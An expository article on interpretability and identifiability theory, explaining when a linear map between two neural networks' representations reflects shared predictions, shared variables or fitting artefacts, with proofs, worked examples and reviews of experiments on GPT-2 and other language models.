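# When a linear map between two models' representations is meaningful: the test from identifiability theory

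## Representations, linear maps and identifiability

A linear map can often translate one neural network's internal representations into another's, even if the networks started from different random weights or different companies built them. Multiplying the vector that one network computes for an input by a suitable matrix gives a vector close to the one the other network computes for the same input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use such maps to compare models and to carry tools from one model to another. It is less clear what a good map means. Identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies what data can determine about a model, offers a way to decide.

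### From input to prediction

A network processes an input in layers, each of which takes in a vector and computes a new one. The vector at a given layer is the network's representation of the input there, and the vector's length is the layer's width. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a running vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or part of a word). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

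The last step turns a representation into a prediction. Take a small classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and cars, and whose last layer has a width of two. For one picture x it computes the embedding f(x) = (2, 1). It also stores one vector per label, the unembedding g(y): say (1, 1) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (−1, 0) for car. The dot product of embedding and unembedding gives each label a score, its logit. Here the logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −2 for car. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

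p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Cat gets about 73%, dog 27% and car less than 1%. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities as they were.

A language model ends in the same way, with the text so far in place of the picture and the possible next tokens (about 50,000 in OpenAI's GPT-2) in place of the labels. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) show that the same formula covers ordinary classifiers, the text models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, and some image models trained without human labels. A theorem about the formula therefore applies to all of them.

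### Directions as tools

Much of interpretability relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) states as the claim that intermediate layers store features linearly. A property of the input, such as the presence of a cat, would then correspond to a direction in the space of representations.

Three common tools work with such directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a representation h. A linear probe amounts to a direction w, and its score is the dot product w·h. A probe that works shows that h carries a signal correlated with the property, but, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out, it does not show that the network uses that signal. A steering direction is a vector added to h while the model runs, to change its behaviour. One common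 choice is the difference between the average representations of two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions, its features, from a learned dictionary with many more entries than h has dimensions.

Each tool is specific to the model it was built on, and a map between models could make it reusable on another. An SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, according to Sharkey and colleagues, so training a new one for every model takes a lot of computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred an SAE from a language model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million and then trained it further. Reaching about 90% explained variance this way took 30–50% less computation than starting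 from scratch. Transfer is useful in fewer situations for probes. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, consider a company that monitors its language model with probes and then upgrades the model. They write that if the company still has the labelled texts, training a new probe takes few resources and usually works better than transferring the old one. A transferred probe helps when the texts have been deleted, are private or belong to an outside vendor.

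If different networks learn the same features, there is also a scientific benefit, because a finding about one network applies to some degree to all of them. Sharkey and colleagues note that, by early 2025, the vast majority of work on the mechanisms inside networks had dealt with only three families of models, and they treat how far the conclusions hold for other models as an open question.

### How to fit a map

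To fit a map from model A to model B, one runs both models on the same inputs and records the vectors h_A and h_B for each input. Linear regression then finds the matrix M and constant vector b that minimize the average squared distance between M h_A + b and h_B. The two models can have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large entries in M, and they fit on neutral text without any labels for the concepts they later study. They fit the map from B to A separately, and in general it is not the inverse of the map from A to B.

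The matrix can be very large compared with the data. Two of the models Alpman and Altun use have widths of 2,560 and 4,096, so an unrestricted matrix from the first to the second has about 10.5 million entries. Their basic set-up has only 600 sentences. Each coordinate of the target then has 2,560 adjustable coefficients and 600 values to match, and regression without a penalty can normally match them exactly, whatever the second model has learned. A perfect fit on the fitting data may therefore not be evidence that the two representations are related. Alpman and Altun avoid this problem by allowing only a rotation, a map that preserves lengths and angles within the space that the sentences span.

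The usual remedy is to score the map on inputs that were not used to fit it. The score is usually R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the map's squared error to the total squared distance of the target vectors from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the map does no better than always guessing the mean. On new inputs the value can fall below 0. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports a study that used this method with 11 models, which form 110 ordered pairs. For each of nine kinds of text, the study used 600 prompts for fitting and 200 for evaluation. As a control, the researchers also shuffled the target vectors among the prompts before fitting, to remove any true correspondence between the source and target vectors.

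R-squared weights each direction by how much the representations vary along it. If a direction accounts for 1% of the variance in model B, a map can miss it completely and still have an R-squared of 0.99. A probe, or anything else carried through the map, may depend on that direction. Consistent with this, Alpman and Altun found that maps with a better fit did not transfer probes better.

### Two other measures of similarity

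Many comparisons report a similarity score without using a map for anything. The two best-known scores differ in what they ignore.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two models' representations without matching individual neurons. It finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose projections correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is an average of the correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, consider CCA well suited to networks because it is invariant to any invertible linear change to either representation, with or without a shift.

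Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the similarities between inputs in each model. It subtracts the mean from each model's representations, computes the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs, and measures how well the two models' tables of dot products agree. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by the same factor does not change the score, but stretching it along one direction does.

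In the toy classifier, for example, we can double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding. The picture's embedding becomes (4, 1), the unembedding for cat becomes (0.5, 1), and the logits are still 3, 2 and −2. The predictions stay the same for every picture. CCA between the old and new embeddings is 1, and so is the R-squared of a linear fit. But CKA drops to about 0.86 if the two coordinates were originally uncorrelated and had equal variance.

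Whether that drop is a flaw depends on the question being asked. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) argues that a similarity measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave a model's predictions the same, which favors CCA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed CKA for this use, takes the opposite view, on the grounds that training by gradient descent depends on how a representation is stretched and that networks with different random starts tend to agree on which directions are large.

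They also tested the measures by training ten image classifiers of the same design from different starting points and, for each layer of one network, looking for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA between 1.4% and 10.6%, depending on how one averages the correlations. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, so the gap is less general than these figures suggest. A measure must tell neighbouring layers apart to score well, so a low score does not mean that the representations have nothing in common. Predictions do not determine how a representation is stretched, so if two models agree on the stretching, that agreement must come from something else, such as the data or the way training works.

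### What data can determine

Suppose that y = a·b·x, and someone measures x and y to find the constants a and b. If y is always six times x, then the product ab is 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. More measurements will not help, because all these pairs predict the same data. Statisticians say that the product is identifiable, but the separate constants are not. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number has no observable effect. The set of these rescalings is the ambiguity of the model, and a and b are identifiable up to it.

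The weights of a neural network are not identifiable either. Roeder and colleagues note that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Work on identifiability in deep learning has therefore turned from weights to representations. The doubled and halved classifier above is the same case as a and b, with vectors instead of numbers. Applying any invertible matrix to the embeddings, with a matching correction to the unembeddings, leaves every logit unchanged, so no data on predictions can distinguish these versions of the model.

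*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers have both called identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training produces the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations such as rotations or invertible linear maps. It is structurally identifiable if training recovers the variables that generated the data, again up to a stated class of transformations.

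Suppose a dataset contains pictures of a white square on a black background, and only the square's horizontal position and size vary. A network might represent each picture by two numbers, the amount of white in the left half and the amount in the right half. If every training run ended with these two numbers, or some linear mixture of them, the representation would be statistically identifiable up to linear maps. But the pictures were generated from position and size, and no linear map turns the two amounts of white into those. Any two such networks would therefore match perfectly up to a linear map, though neither would have recovered the variables that generated the data. Ruling this out requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which statistical identifiability often doesn't need.

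### Three readings of a good fit

Suppose, then, that a linear map from model A to model B reaches a high R-squared. There are three ways to read the result.

The most ambitious claim is that both models encode the same variables of the world. This is similar to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they grow. The claim implies structural identifiability for both models, and it would explain why features found in one model reappear in another.

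A linear map may also fit because the two models make the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the variety of outputs, models that make the same predictions have last-layer embeddings that are linear transformations of each other. In that case, the map adds no evidence about the world beyond the shared predictions, which may themselves reflect real regularities.

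Finally, the fit may be an artefact of the fitting or the measurement, as in the example with 600 sentences and 10.5 million entries. Similarity scores have a related problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores such as CKA are above zero even for unrelated representations, and that this baseline rises with the width of the models relative to the number of inputs.

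Each of these readings can be true of part of the same fit. Chance is the easiest to check, using held-out inputs and shuffled pairs. Shared variables and equal predictions are much harder to tell apart, because we would expect a good linear map at the last layer from either. If the condition on outputs holds and two models predict exactly the same probabilities for every input, R-squared between their embeddings is 1, whether the coordinates correspond to position and size or to white on the left and white on the right. Equal predictions don't guarantee a linear map between earlier layers, because further nonlinear steps lie between those layers and the prediction.

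## Why equal predictions force a linear map at the last layer

Suppose two models assign the same probability to every label on every input. If their last layers have the same width M and the labels are varied enough, a single M-by-M matrix turns every last-layer embedding of one model into the corresponding embedding of the other, even if the models differ in depth, training data and starting weights. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2020 by adapting earlier results on nonlinear independent component analysis, a method for recovering hidden variables from mixed signals. The proof is only a few lines long and gives a formula for the matrix.

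### The proof

Write f and g for the embedding and unembedding of model 1, and f′ and g′ for those of model 2. Take an input x and two labels, y and y₀. Both models give the two labels the same probabilities, so they also give the same ratio:

p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) = p′(y | x) / p′(y₀ | x).

Within one model, the sum in the softmax formula is the same for y and y₀, so it cancels. Taking logarithms of both sides leaves

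(1) f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

The argument has to use ratios of probabilities because the two models' logits can differ even when their predictions are equal. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that two sets of logits give the same probabilities exactly when, for each input, all the logits in one set differ from those in the other by the same constant. Subtracting one label's logit from another's removes that constant.

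Equation (1) is a single linear equation, and f′(x) has M unknown coordinates, so we need M such equations. Keep y₀ fixed and choose M other labels, y₁ to y_M. Put the M difference vectors g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and build L′ from model 2 in the same way. With ᵀ for the transpose, the M equations together become

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).

If the columns of L′ are linearly independent, L′ᵀ has an inverse, and multiplying by it gives

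(2) f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′)⁻ᵀ Lᵀ,

where ⁻ᵀ means the inverse of the transpose. The input x does not appear in L or L′. The same A therefore works for every input on which the models agree about these M + 1 labels.

A similar relation holds for the unembeddings. Substituting (2) into (1) shows that, for any label y, the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) and Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) have the same dot product with every embedding f(x). If the embeddings span the whole M-dimensional space, two vectors with that property must be equal, so

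(3) g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Predictions determine only these differences. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding adds c·f(x) to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. Roeder and colleagues state the result for the unembeddings themselves, which is slightly too strong. If a label's unembedding is zero, adding a nonzero c changes it to c, and no matrix maps zero to c. Nielsen and colleagues state the result for the differences.

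Many classifiers also add a bias b(y) to each logit. Roeder and colleagues include this case by appending a 1 to every embedding and b(y) to every unembedding. The theorem then applies to the longer vectors, and the map between the original embeddings multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

### The diversity condition

The proof assumed that the embeddings f(x) span the whole representation space and that the unembedding differences g(y) − g(y₀) do too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines these two assumptions together as the diversity condition.

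The second half sets a minimum number of labels. K labels give K − 1 differences from y₀, and every other difference is a combination of these, so K must be at least M + 1 to get M independent differences. The classifier for cats, dogs and cars has three labels and a width of two, so it has just enough labels. Subtracting the unembedding for car gives (2, 1) for cat and (2, 0) for dog, which are independent because neither is a multiple of the other.

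If we remove the car label, the only difference left is cat minus dog, which is (0, 1), so the predictions depend only on the second coordinate of the embedding. The first coordinate can be anything. It might be zero for every picture in one model and the square of the second coordinate in another. The two models then make the same predictions, but no matrix turns the first model's embeddings into the second's.

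Having enough labels does not guarantee the condition, since even a thousand unembeddings can all lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues consider this unlikely in a deep network, because the unembeddings start out as random vectors, which are exactly dependent with probability zero. The argument is weaker for near-dependence after training. If one column of L′ is almost a combination of the others, L′ still has an inverse, but a tiny change in the unembeddings can greatly change A. In the published version of their paper, they suggest choosing other labels until the matrices no longer have this problem, and leave a detailed analysis to later work.

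Language models usually have far more labels than the condition requires. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has a width of about a thousand, so Nielsen and colleagues regard the condition as easily satisfied. An ordinary image classifier may have too few labels. With ten classes and a width of 64, it has at most nine independent differences, which leaves at least 55 dimensions that equal predictions do not constrain. Contrastively trained models that pick the matching image patch out of a batch have plenty of labels, because every patch in the batch counts as one.

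If the widths are equal, only one of the two models needs to satisfy the condition. If model 1 does, the values of Lᵀ f(x) span all M dimensions. The values of L′ᵀ f′(x) must then span them too, which requires L′ to be invertible. For models of different widths, Marconato and colleagues prove a more general result about the parts of the representations that affect the predictions.

### What predictions leave open

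The converse is easier to prove. Take any model and any invertible matrix A, and replace f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg. The new logit is

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g = f·g,

which is the old one. Every invertible A thus gives a model with the same predictions, and by the theorem there are no others of the same width, apart from those that also shift all the unembeddings by a common vector. This is the complete ambiguity of the last layer under the diversity condition.

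More data cannot narrow down A, just as it cannot narrow down the constants a and b. For the smallest GPT-2, with width 768, A has about 590,000 entries, and the predictions determine none of them. Other aspects of training may still favour one version over another. For example, a penalty on large weights differs between versions.

### A worked example

Let both models have three labels and a width of two. The unembeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model 1, and (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) in model 2. With the first label as y₀, L is the identity matrix and L′ has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). Formula (2) then gives

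A = [ 0.5, 0 ; −0.5, 1 ],

with the semicolon separating the rows, so A turns an embedding (a, b) into (0.5a, b − 0.5a). For two inputs this gives:

| Input | Embedding in model 1 | Embedding in model 2 | Logits in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0, 1, 2 |
| x₂ | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | 0, 2, −1 |

Both models assign the third label a probability of about 67% for x₁ and the second label about 84% for x₂, so nobody could distinguish the models by their outputs.

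The geometry is quite different, though. In model 1 the two embeddings are at right angles and have the same length, about 2.24. In model 2 they are 135 degrees apart (a cosine of about −0.71), and their lengths are about 1.58 and 2.24. Someone who compares inputs by cosine similarity, as is common, would conclude from model 1 that x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and from model 2 that they are nearly opposite.

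The individual neurons do not correspond either. The second coordinate in model 2 mixes both coordinates of model 1. An input with the embedding (1, 0) in model 1 activates one neuron there, but its embedding in model 2 is (0.5, −0.5), which activates both.

### What the map preserves

An invertible linear map takes straight lines to straight lines and planes to planes, so if a linear probe for some property exists in one model, one exists in the other. For example, if a flat boundary separates the embeddings of English texts from those of French texts in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the other. If a linear formula recovers the length of a text from f, another linear formula with different coefficients recovers it from f′. A group of embeddings also spans the same number of dimensions in both models.

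The linear map also keeps parallel directions parallel. In language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, for unembeddings under the diversity condition, two such differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest", whatever text comes before. This condition depends only on the model's predictions, so if the differences are parallel in one model, they are parallel in every model with the same predictions.

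Marconato and colleagues prove a similar all-or-none result for certain probes. Suppose a model would answer yes or no if the question "Is the text written in English?" followed a text, and a linear probe can recover the relative probabilities of the two answers from the embedding of the text alone. If the probe works because the embedding of text plus question is a linear function of the embedding of the text, then all models with the same predictions allow such a probe. These results don't require the property to be meaningful, since, as they point out, the differences between meaningless strings of characters could also be parallel.

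The linear map does not in general preserve lengths, angles, distances, the axes that belong to single neurons, or sparsity (how few coordinates are active at once). Two models can therefore make equal predictions even if two concepts are orthogonal in only one of them, or if an input has a different nearest neighbour in each. A neuron that responds to one thing in model 1 may also have no counterpart in model 2.

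### What a fitted map adds

If two models meet the theorem's conditions, a linear map between their last layers must fit perfectly. Finding that fit adds no evidence beyond the models' equal predictions, which we can establish by comparing their outputs alone.

Agreement on something that predictions do not determine would be more informative. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten language models of several architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he ranked all pairs of texts from a common set by how far apart the model's next-token predictions were. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.88. When he ranked the pairs by the distance between last-layer activations instead, it was 0.61. A lower correlation is expected, but 0.61 is still well above zero, and the linear identifiability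 theorem does not explain why.

The formula for A can also be used to check a fitted map. A depends only on the unembeddings, which are in the files of any model with public weights. For two models with the same width and vocabulary, one can therefore calculate A without running either on any text. Relation (3) must hold for every token, so 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 give about 38 million equations for the 590,000 entries of A. If no matrix comes close to satisfying them, the models do not make the same predictions.

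If one does, the next step is to apply it to the embeddings of new inputs and compare its error with that of the fitted map. If the errors are about the same, equal predictions are enough to account for the fit. If the fitted map does much better, the fit needs another explanation. Comparing the two maps' outputs is safer than comparing their entries, because regression determines a matrix only along directions in which the embeddings vary.

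Real models, however, never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the average gap between two models' predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be arbitrarily small even when their embeddings are far from linearly related. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well linear maps work between trained networks.

### The original experiments

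Roeder and colleagues ran several experiments to test how close trained networks come to the ideal case. They measured similarity by the average correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

Their simplest test was a simulation designed to meet all the assumptions. The inputs were points in a plane, labeled by which of 18 sectors around the origin they fell in, with 20 further input dimensions of noise to make the task harder. The networks' embeddings had width two, so three labels would have been enough. To make sure the networks could represent the correct answer exactly, the researchers first trained one network on the sectors and used its outputs as the ground truth for two new networks of the same design. After about 4,000 training steps, the correlation between the two had reached its maximum, and a plot of one aligned embedding against the other was close to a straight line.

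A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The networks saw a patch from the top half of a picture and had to find the matching patch from the bottom half among those in the batch. The batch size was 256 and the embedding width was 64, so there were enough labels. The correlation between independently trained networks rose during training, and it also rose with the amount of data and the size of the hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units). We would expect this if more data and larger networks bring the predictions closer together, but the experiment did not measure the gap between the predictions, so it cannot show that this was the reason.

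Roeder and colleagues ran the four downloadable sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and compared every pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier ones. Noisy, low-variance directions can produce high canonical correlations by accident, so they reduced each representation to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variance before computing the correlations, a method called SVCCA. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. In the published version of the paper, the mean correlation at the last layer approaches 1.0.

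The contrast between layers fits the theorem well, since the theorem covers only the last layer and all the layers come from the same training data. But it is not quite a test of the theorem, because the four models violate its assumptions in two ways: they have different widths and do not predict equally well. The reduction also excluded some directions from the comparison, except in the smallest model when all 768 were kept.

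### Affine maps between newer language models

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) took one model's final hidden state, the embedding f(x), and applied an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector). They then fed the result to another model's output layer without further training.

They began with five models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others that turn texts into vectors. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on a target model's vectors, fitted a map from a source model to the target, and then gave the classifier the mapped vectors. The classifier lost little accuracy on most tasks. For example, its accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics fell from 92.6% to 91.6% with OpenAI's model as the source and Gemini as the target. Some losses were larger. With Gemini as the source and Cohere as the target, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.2% on classifying questions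 and from 65.0% to 56.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A classifier with four classes depends on at most three directions in the embedding space because, as before, four classes give at most three independent differences. High accuracy after mapping shows that the map works well for those three directions, but it doesn't test the thousands of others.

They also fitted the map on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. Accuracy on the news articles was then 71–86%, depending on the pair of models, compared with 92–93% for a classifier trained and tested on the target's own vectors. On the question task it was 58–66%, compared with 95–97%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two output spaces is largely independent of the task. The news results give this some support, but accuracy on the questions was lower by 30 points or more, so the conclusion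 seems too strong to me as a general statement about any pair of models.

For text generation, they used chat models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They fitted each map by ridge regression on 4,000 examples and matched the two models' tokens by their position in the text. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

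| Source of the embeddings | Model that supplies the output layer | Source alone | Output model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 70 | 21 |

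The combined accuracy follows the source model's accuracy. Gorbett and Jana infer that the quality of the source's representations limits performance, not the output layer. In the row with Qwen and the small Gemma model, a map that reproduced Gemma's own embeddings would have given Gemma's own answers and scored about 22%. The combination scored 68%, so the map must have done something else, probably sending Qwen's signal for each answer letter to roughly the right place in Gemma's output space. A map can thus be useful between models whose predictions differ widely, but in that case its success is not evidence that the two sets of embeddings are linear transformations of each other.

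Free-form answers were harder. On 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, two language models scored the better combinations 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10 and the larger models on their own 6.5 to 7.1. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the score correlated strongly (r = 0.90) with how often the two tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, produced the same token at the same position.

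One reason for this may be that the theorem assumes both models choose among the same labels. Marconato and colleagues suspect that a version of their result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they have not proved it. A more practical reason is that mismatched tokens make it hard to pair up the hidden states. But the tokenizers alone don't determine the score. A map from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13, while the reverse map, which involves the same two tokenizers, scored 1.86. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B share a tokenizer, yet the map from the smaller to the larger scored only 1.83.

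The proof does not require the two models to have matching architectures, objectives or training data, although Gorbett and Jana describe the theorem as guaranteed only for models that match in all three. These similarities matter only because they make the models more likely to end up with similar predictions.

They also repeated the MMLU test with maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last layer, accuracy was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. One block earlier, it was 67% and 0% respectively, and at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth it was 0% in both directions. They conclude that linear compatibility arises only in the last one or two layers.

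The design does not support that conclusion for the middle layers. The researchers fitted a map to a middle layer of the target model and then passed the result to the target's output layer, skipping the layers in between. Even a perfect copy of the target's own middle-layer vector could fail this test, because the output layer normally receives vectors that the remaining layers have already processed. The researchers also report that the maps fitted the training data to machine precision at every depth. Such a fit would be extraordinary with about 1.55 million pairs of tokens and a few thousand coefficients per coordinate, so the figure probably describes the accuracy of the equation solver. Chen and colleagues, however, transferred features between models using affine maps between residual streams.

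## Models of different width and directions the output ignores

Many comparisons fall outside the equal-width theorem. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096 and Gemma-2-2B a width of 2,304, so no invertible matrix can map one model's embeddings to the other's. A classifier with few labels relative to its width cannot satisfy the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that requires neither equal widths nor the diversity condition. It still gives a linear map, but only between the parts of the two representations that affect the predictions.

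### The part of a representation that reaches the output

From here on, d rather than M stands for the width, because M will stand for a subspace. Let F be the span of a model's embeddings, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. Let G be the span of its unembedding differences g(y) − g(y₀). Under the diversity condition, F and G are both the whole d-dimensional space. Without it, either can be smaller, like a plane in three-dimensional space.

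The orthogonal projector onto a subspace is the matrix that sends every vector to the nearest point of that subspace. It doesn't move vectors that already lie there, so P_F leaves every embedding alone and P_G leaves every unembedding difference alone. We can therefore insert both into the logit differences, which determine the predictions:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)ᵀ P_F P_G (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The product P_F P_G may discard some directions. To describe what is left, let M be the projection of all of G onto F, and N the projection of all of F onto G. These subspaces always have the same dimension. Marconato and colleagues prove that replacing each embedding with its projection onto M, and each unembedding difference with its projection onto N, leaves every logit difference unchanged.

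In the simplest case, the embeddings span the whole space, and M and N both equal G. M and N differ if F and G are tilted relative to each other. For example, if all embeddings are multiples of (1, 0) and all unembedding differences are multiples of (1, 1), then M is the line through (1, 0) and N is the line through (1, 1).

Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of M the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank, or number of linearly independent rows, of a table that can be computed from the model's outputs alone. The table has a row for each text x and a column for each token y, and each entry is the logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x). Two models that make the same predictions have the same table, so they have the same effective complexity even if their widths differ.

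### The theorem for any two widths

Take two models of any widths, and mark everything that belongs to the second with a prime. They make the same predictions if and only if M and M′ have the same dimension and there are matrices A and B such that, for every input x and label y,

P_M′ f′(x) = A P_M f(x),

P_N′ (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = B P_N (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Here A must map M one-to-one onto M′, B must map N one-to-one onto N′, and AᵀB must equal P_M P_N, so that the dot products are the same in both models. Marconato and colleagues call this relation extended linear equivalence. If the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, all the projectors are the identity matrix, B is A⁻ᵀ, and the result reduces to the earlier theorem. The proof also starts from ratios of probabilities, but it uses pseudo-inverses, which undo a matrix only on the directions that the matrix doesn't discard.

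The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the embedding. Any component orthogonal to all the unembedding differences has no effect on the logit differences, so a second model can replace it with any function of the input, even a highly nonlinear one. A component that merely lies outside M can still affect the logit differences. In the tilted example, adding (0, 1) to an embedding doesn't change its projection onto M, but it does change its dot product with (1, 1). Only multiples of (1, −1) can be added without changing that dot product.

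### An example in three dimensions

Suppose model 1 has width three and three labels, with unembeddings (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). An embedding (a, b, c) then gives the logits 2c, a + 2c and b + 2c. The third coordinate adds the same amount to all three logits, so it does not affect the softmax output. If the embeddings span all three dimensions, M and N are both the plane of the first two coordinates.

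Model 2 has the same unembeddings but replaces c with c². Model 3 has width two and drops the third coordinate. The table shows three inputs for which a = 1 and b = 2.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| x₂ | (1, 2, −1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| x₃ | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 9) | (1, 2) |

All three models give the labels probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67% on each of these inputs, and their probabilities also match on every other input. But no linear map, with or without an added constant, takes model 1's embeddings to model 2's. In model 1, x₁ lies halfway between x₂ and x₃, and such a map would keep it halfway, which would make its third coordinate in model 2 equal to 5 instead of 1. No function takes model 2's embeddings to model 1's, because x₁ and x₂ have the same embedding in model 2 and different ones in model 1. On the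 plane M, the map between the two models is the identity.

Two models can make identical predictions even when the best linear map between their last-layer representations has a low R-squared. Suppose c is symmetric around zero and independent of a and b. Then c² is uncorrelated with all three coordinates of model 1. If c² accounts for 60% of the variance in model 2, the best linear map from model 1 reaches an R-squared of only 0.4. To test the theorem, one should project the two sets of embeddings onto M and M′ respectively before fitting the map.

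### Ignored directions in trained language models

Large language models have directions that come close to this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly the logits depend on each of 768 orthogonal directions. The values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have hardly any effect on the logits. Neurons called entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

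The neurons still affect the predictions indirectly. GPT-2 rescales the final vector to a standard size before applying the unembedding, so a larger component in the ignored directions shrinks the rest of the vector and makes the prediction less confident. The theorem allows f to be any function and doesn't account for this rescaling. In a model that rescales, the ignored component can point anywhere within its subspace, but its length is partly constrained.

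Sparse autoencoders pick up such directions too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) compares the features of an SAE from layer 25 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B with the ten directions that affect the logits least. Only 0.4% of the features were substantially aligned with these directions. Three quarters of those were dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens, and the aligned features made up 40% of all dense features. Even if another model made the same next-token predictions, that would give us little reason to expect these aligned features in it.

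There may be other reasons to expect directions that the output ignores. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies how transformers learn features that don't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and later positions can use the hidden layers of earlier ones, so a feature can develop because it is useful elsewhere in the text.

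In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on random games of Othello and probed for the state of each square on the board. Some squares have no influence on which moves are legal next. Linear probes on the hidden layers recovered the states of these squares better than chance but less well than those of squares that do affect the legal moves, and the gap grew with depth. I expect training to put even less pressure on the model to keep this information at the last layer, because no later position uses that layer's vector.

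### Relational linearity

Marconato and colleagues next ask which linear properties still hold under all these distortions. The earlier probe for English text relies on a property they call relational linearity, which concerns a text s followed by a query q.

Let q again be "Is the text written in English?", and write f(s + q) for the embedding of the text followed by the question. The dot product of this embedding with g(yes) − g(no) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The query is relationally linear if a fixed linear formula gives the same number from the embedding of the text alone:

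(g(yes) − g(no))·f(s + q) = w·f(s) + c, for every text s.

If the right-hand side is 3 for an English news report, the model gives "yes" about 20 times the probability of "no" when asked the question. The vector w is then a linear probe for the model's answer, which may be wrong.

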